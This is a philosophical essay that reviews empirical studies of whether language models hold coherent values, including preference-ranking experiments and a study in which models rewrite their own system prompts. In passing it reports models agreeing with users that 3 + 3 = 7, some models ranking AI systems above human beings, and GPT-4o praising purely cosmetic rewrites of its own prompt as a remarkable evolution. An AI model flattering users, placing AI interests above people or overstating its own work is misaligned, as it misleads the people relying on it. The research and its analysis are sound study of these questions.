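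By this test, some language models have limited commitments. When a user insisted that 3 + 3 = 7, OpenAI's GPT-3 often agreed, while its successor GPT-4 kept to the right answer. Fleig-Goldstein takes this as a sign that GPT-4 has a real commitment to rational norms. By contrast, when asked for a room with no elephant, some image generators draw an elephant, apologise when the user complains, and then draw another.

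The test helps with a problem that Greif raised for Street, which was how to distinguish someone who underrates a value from someone who has given it up. Two people might both eat meat to survive on a desert island, but one thinks this is wrong and the other thinks survival is a legitimate exception. With more willpower, only the first would act differently. We could test a language model similarly, by removing an obstacle and seeing whether its conduct moves closer to the principle it states.

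But it is too weak a test of valuing. The experimenter chooses the goal, and any system that pursues it flexibly enough counts as committed to it. A chess program that searches more selectively when its clock runs low would count as somewhat committed to winning. On Street's account, to value winning, the program would also have to take winning to be worth something, and adapting to a shortage of time doesn't show that it does.

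Lu (2026), in *Meta-ethics and AI*, argues that an AI system has an ethics of its own only if it can work out which moral principles it should follow, intend to act on them, and revise them when it finds them inconsistent. Lu doesn't require consciousness but thinks that current language models lack all three capacities. They produce moral sentences by predicting the next word, they avoid harm because developers constrain them, and when further training changes their behaviour, they are adjusting to rewards rather than reconsidering a principle.

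A Humean constructivist should not be persuaded by the first two of these arguments. Lu credits AlphaGo, a program that beat the best human players of the board game Go, with something like insight into the game, while acknowledging that it picks whichever move it calculates is most likely to win. A simple description of how a program selects its output therefore doesn't rule out insight. It also doesn't matter that developers instilled a model's principles, since Nora's sympathy for her patients is her own even though natural selection and her parents instilled it. The third argument is more serious, because Street tests each value against the agent's other values. If a system's values never change in response to one another, it is doubtful that they belong to a single standpoint. The values also have to be fairly stable before anyone can test them against one another.

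### Coherent choices

The best-known evidence of stable values in language models comes from *Utility Engineering* (Mazeika, Yin and colleagues, 2025), in which 23 models chose between pairs of outcomes. The 500 outcomes included "You receive a pet parrot" and AI systems gaining the legal right to own property. The model had to answer "A" or "B". The researchers asked each question several times, with the outcomes in both orders, to estimate how likely the model was to prefer one to the other.

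They then tried to explain all of a model's choices by giving each outcome *x* an average utility μ(*x*) and a variance σ²(*x*), which measures how much its utility fluctuates from one answer to the next. The probability that the model prefers *x* to *y* is then

P(*x* over *y*) = Φ( (μ(*x*) − μ(*y*)) / √(σ²(*x*) + σ²(*y*)) ),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which rises from 0 to 1. If two outcomes have the same average utility, each wins half the time. If *x* is ahead by 1 and each variance is 0.5, *x* wins about 84 per cent of the time. When one set of numbers predicts nearly all of a model's choices, its preferences form something close to a single ranking.

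This worked well, and better for larger models. Elena's preferences among her three projects were circular, but in the largest models fewer than 1 per cent of sampled triples were circular. The rankings were sometimes alarming, and in some cases a model placed AI systems above human beings. A consistent ranking is no sign of humane values, since Caligula's preferences are also perfectly coherent.

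Later studies confirm that the rankings exist but cast doubt on how much they explain. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) repeated the procedure with seven newer models and outcomes concerning religions, animals, countries and policies. The rankings correctly predicted 94 per cent of choices that the researchers had not used to fit them. The study then used these rankings in behavioural experiments and found a gap between what a model prefers when asked and what works as an incentive for it. If Alex always ranked health above pleasure in a questionnaire but the prospect of better health never influenced him, we would doubt that the questionnaire had captured what he values.

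*Incoherent Values?* (2026) tested models on outcomes that differ only in degree. Anyone who thinks pain is bad, for example, should rank severe pain below moderate pain and moderate pain below mild pain. Current models were substantially less coherent on these tests than the earlier work suggested. The paper recommends some scepticism about claims of emergent values until models pass such tests almost every time. People whose judgments change with the order of the cases might not meet this demanding standard either. But misranking degrees of the same thing is a worse sign than being unsure how to compare unrelated things.

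*LLMs Contain Multitudes* (2026) argues that a model's preferences change with the context in which people use it, and observes that Mazeika and colleagues treated leftover inconsistencies as random variation. This is reasonable if the inconsistencies are random. But if a woman is strict at work and lenient at home, averaging her answers gives a moderate view that she holds in neither place. Similarly, a model might have one set of preferences as a legal assistant and another as a companion, and a single ranking averaged across both roles might describe neither.

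Models don't reliably adopt the values that users instruct them to have. In *The Failure Happens Before the Drift*, Atif, Saha and Choudhury (2026) had three models play about 1,200 characters, each with values taken from a respondent to an international survey. In about 4,000 conversations, more than half of the characters failed from the outset to express their assigned values, and another 2 to 7 per cent drifted away from them later. Models evidently have dispositions that a description of someone else's values doesn't simply replace.

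### Moral judgments under different wording

If a model has moral values, its judgment of a case should stay the same when the wording changes. In *Incoherent by Design?* (August 2026), Nokhiz, Ruwanpathirana and Nissenbaum tested this on three fairly small models: Mistral-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and GPT-OSS-20B. They used four scenarios. In one, a woman dying with dementia asks every morning where her dead husband is, and her child tells her he is at the grocery store. For each scenario, the researchers wrote three prompts emphasising duties, three emphasising consequences and three emphasising character. Each model answered all 36 prompts, and the researchers translated the 108 answers into formal logic with the help of another model. They then looked for contradictions between answers to prompts of the same kind, so that a model could not fail merely by switching between moral theories.

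Across all scenarios, 19 of 108 pairs of answers conflicted (about 18 per cent). The rate was 25 per cent for prompts about duty, 19 per cent for those about consequences and 8 per cent for those about character. Conflicts were especially common in the dementia case with prompts about duty, where 7 of 9 pairs conflicted (78 per cent).

Some of these conflicts look harmless. In the dementia case, one of Llama's answers based the rightness of the lie on motives and consequences, and another based it on weighing honesty against protecting the mother from harm. Nokhiz and colleagues counted a conflict because the first answer mentions facts and the second an obligation to weigh things, but a sensible person could say both in the same conversation. Their prompts also pushed the model towards opposite answers. One described the lie as breaking a universal duty to tell the truth, and another described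 telling the truth as putting a rigid rule before the duty to protect someone vulnerable. The study shows that small models respond to such pressure, but 78 per cent is a poor estimate of how often they contradict themselves.

A model may also use several moral theories without being inconsistent. In *Understanding Moral Reasoning Trajectories in Large Language Models*, Huang, Kwak and An (2026) had three larger models reason about 1,200 moral questions in four steps. At each step, another model divided 100 points among five theories, such as utilitarianism and Kantian ethics, according to how much the reasoning relied on each. The theory with the most points changed from one step to the next 55 to 58 per cent of the time, and it stayed the same throughout in only 16 to 18 per cent of the models' chains of reasoning. These changes may be small, however, because the leading theory often had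 only about a third of the points.

Mixing theories also seemed to help. In a related experiment with six OpenAI models, those that reasoned in steps and could draw on any theory agreed with the standard answers 61 per cent of the time, compared with 53 per cent when they had to keep to one. A constructivist should expect this, since most people care about promises, consequences and character, and reflection consists largely of testing these concerns against one another. But chains of reasoning that often switched theories were 1.29 times as susceptible to persuasion, so some of the switching may reflect a lack of settled priorities.

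### Justifications, deliberation and action

Someone's values should show in both what she decides and how she defends it. *Reasoning or Rhetoric?* (Kasat, Singh and colleagues, March 2026) compared the decisions and justifications of 13 models on six familiar dilemmas, including whether Heinz should steal a drug he can't afford to save his dying wife. Models acting as judges sorted more than 600 responses into the psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg's six stages of moral development, which run from fear of punishment to universal principles. About 86 per cent of the responses fell into the two highest stages, compared with only about 20 per cent of human reasoning.

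For most models, the justification fitted the choice fairly well. The association was 0.61, on a scale where 0 means no connection and 1 a perfect one. But several models, especially GPT-OSS-120B, Llama 4 Scout and Qwen3-80B, regularly gave high-minded justifications for choices that the researchers associated with lower stages. The gap was smallest in large models trained specifically to reason. Kasat and colleagues suggest that models have learned the language of mature moral reasoning from training, without the development that normally produces it, which they call "moral ventriloquism".

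The mismatch is hard to interpret because people at different stages can make the same choice. One man refuses to steal the drug because he is afraid of prison, and another because he respects the law. The finding still matters for how we identify a standpoint, because if a model would give the same high-stage justification whatever it chose, that justification is poor evidence of what it values.

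In *Pseudo-Deliberation in Language Models*, Rakshit, Zhang and Shen (May 2026) tested whether a model's conduct fits its values better when it thinks before acting. They used 4,941 situations in which someone asks for advice. They first asked a model which of ten basic values, such as security, achievement and benevolence, it ought to encourage in each situation. The model then wrote its advice, once immediately and once after four steps of reasoning. Judging models scored how closely the values expressed in the advice matched those the model had stated, with 1 for a perfect match. The researchers tested GPT-4o on the full set and compared it with three other models on 500 of the situations.

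| Model | Advice given immediately | Advice after reasoning | Random answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.453 | 0.415 | 0.303 |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 0.477 | 0.498 | 0.307 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.477 | 0.432 | 0.284 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.442 | 0.399 | 0.302 |

All four models did better than chance, but reasoning made the match worse in three of them. GPT-4o often mentioned power, achievement and stimulation in its reasoning but left them out of its advice. It more often kept security and concern for everyone's welfare. Rewriting the finished advice improved the match more reliably than correcting the reasoning.

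Part of this gap may be good judgment. A friend who believes achievement matters may think about your career and your health and still advise you only to rest, because she has decided that your health matters more today. The scoring treats silence about a value as neutrality, so a model whose stated values include encouraging achievement would lose marks for the same advice. But this doesn't explain why a model's advice fits its stated values better when it doesn't reason at all. If a few steps of reasoning can take a model further from its stated values, we can't assume that longer reflection would reveal what it really values.

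None of these gaps shows that a model has no values. Alex can value his health and still smoke, and Huck Finn's affection for Jim conflicts with the principles Huck would state. It is reasonable to attribute a value to a model when the value appears in what the model states, chooses and does, and holds up under different wording. GPT-4's refusal to accept that 3 + 3 = 7 might qualify as a commitment to accuracy. Where the evidence conflicts, there may be no fact about what the model values, and then on Street's theory there would be no fact about what it has reason to do.

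### Models that rewrite their own instructions

In *When LLMs Modify Themselves* (November 2026), Stroganov studied what happens when a model can revise its own declared values. Developers usually write a chatbot's system prompt, the standing instructions it receives before every conversation. In this experiment, each model started with an empty prompt and could write its own. It drafted a prompt, held test conversations with a copy of itself that used the draft, and then adopted or rejected it. It could repeat this up to 20 times or declare that it had finished.

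The six models were Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 from Anthropic, GPT-4o and GPT-5.1 from OpenAI, Grok-4 from xAI and Gemini-3 Pro from Google. Each model ran three times under each of three instructions, for a total of 54 runs and 3,727 test conversations. Under one instruction, the model had no goal and was free to do nothing. Under another, it was to create a happier version of itself, and under the third, a better version, deciding for itself what "better" meant. The table gives the number of runs in which the model declared itself finished.

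| Model | No goal | Happier | Better | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 9 of 9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 9 of 9 |
| Grok-4 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 6 of 9 |
| GPT-5.1 | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 1 of 3 | 4 of 9 |
| Gemini-3 Pro | 2 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 2 of 9 |
| GPT-4o | 1 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 1 of 9 |

Both Claude models finished every time, usually after a few rounds, and rejected about 70 per cent of their drafts. GPT-4o finished in 11 per cent of its runs and rejected under 4 per cent of its drafts. Stroganov let one GPT-4o run continue for 101 rounds without it finishing. Much of the revision was cosmetic. At one point GPT-4o described its new draft as a remarkable evolution after replacing "Enhanced" with "Unbounded" and "Innovative" with "Pioneering" and keeping the same eight sections.

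To see whether such changes made a difference, Stroganov had the models answer some of their own test questions under the old prompt and the new one. Each model then judged blind which of its answers was better, and a verdict counted only if it held when the answers were swapped. GPT-4o could not reliably tell the answers apart in any of 20 comparisons. GPT-5.1 preferred the older version in 8 of 18 comparisons and the newer one in 3. Claude Opus preferred the newer version in 7 of 10 comparisons and the older one in 1, but most of its gains came from its first prompt, which was compared with having no prompt.

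Gemini's attempts to become happier went in a loose circle. It described itself as a Weaver, who joins threads together, and then as a Gardener, because a tapestry doesn't grow. It found the Gardener's responsibilities burdensome and became something that resonates with its surroundings, and then a prism, which doesn't have to change its shape for anyone. The same characters returned every four or five rounds. Elena's rankings of her three projects also went in a circle, and more rounds of reflection would not have helped either of them finish.

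### Which values lasted

Stroganov used one of the Claude models to identify the values endorsed in the first and last prompts of every run. Honesty, clarity and curiosity each appeared in at least five of the nine runs for all six models. Helpfulness did so for every model except GPT-4o, where it appeared in four. Safety varied more across models because the Claude models tended to include it as a rule to follow rather than as a value.

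No model adopted deception, manipulation or the pursuit of power as a value. In the runs without a goal, a search of all 134 prompts for terms such as "enslave", "overthrow" and "power-seeking" found no matches. A wider search found a few words such as "exploit", but only in harmless uses, for instance in lists of things to refuse.

Individual values were less stable than this suggests. In 22 of the 54 runs, the model at some point dropped words about honesty, helpfulness, safety or uncertainty that it had included in an earlier prompt. The Claude models did this mostly by shortening the prompt. In one run, Sonnet was told to make itself happier and ended with the eight-word prompt "Truth over performance. Curiosity as pleasure. Thinking together." Gemini and GPT-4o kept adding some value words and removing others, while the total stayed about the same. A model may still hold a value that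 its prompt no longer mentions, just as a person can stop mentioning helpfulness and go on helping. A prompt can also keep the word "honesty" for many rounds without making the model any more honest.

Stroganov also measured how similar the final prompts were by dividing the number of value families that two prompts share by the number that appear in either. If one prompt mentions honesty, curiosity and care, and another mentions honesty, curiosity and growth, they share two out of four and score 0.5. Pairs of final prompts averaged 0.59 when both came from the same model and 0.48 when they came from different models. The difference is modest, though one this large would be very unlikely if the models didn't differ at all. Each model tended to return to its own range of values without settling on a single set, and those ranges overlapped a good deal.

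These ranges were largely there from the start. Stroganov asked five of the models directly about their values, with no system prompt and no opportunity to revise. (Google had withdrawn the sixth, Gemini-3 Pro.) Each model's final prompts were closer to its own direct answers than to any other model's, although the differences were small. Street would expect the outcome of an agent's reflection to depend on its starting values. But the same pattern would appear if the models had hardly reflected and had only written down what they would have said anyway.

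### How deep the revision went

The revision was probably shallow, because only the prompt changed. The model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts and that determine how it responds to any text, stayed the same throughout the experiment. The model relied on the same dispositions to write each draft, judge the test conversations and decide when to stop, so nothing in the process could have changed those dispositions.

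The models spent little time on hard moral questions. When they were trying to become better, 50 to 87 per cent of their test conversations were routine requests for help. Morally difficult cases made up 21 per cent for Claude Opus and 15 per cent for GPT-5.1, but no more than 7 per cent for any of the others. A model that checks whether it explains things clearly has barely tested its honesty against its other values, such as concern for a frightened patient. The models were also too confident in these tests. In 631 notes explaining their decisions, they never considered that a single conversation might have gone well or badly by chance.

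When the models were told to become better, 99 per cent of their prompts mentioned the user, the person they were supposed to help. When they were told to become happier, only 31 per cent did, and for Claude, Grok and GPT-4o the figure was below 10 per cent. References to people in general did not decline in the same way, and some of the Claude prompts still described a relationship with someone without calling that person a user. The models had not necessarily stopped caring about people, if they ever did, but this result suggests that how much a model mentions other people when describing itself depends partly on the goal it is given.

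The agreement among the six models is weak evidence of convergence because their developers trained them on similar kinds of text, and trained all of them to be helpful assistants that refuse harmful requests. One would expect such systems to mention honesty and clarity when asked to describe themselves, and both values were already in the first prompts the models adopted. Freivogel's simulated agents began with randomly chosen commitments, so their agreement could be evidence about the method. None of Stroganov's models began with values like Ann's or Caligula's, so the experiment could not test whether revision would have made such values kinder.
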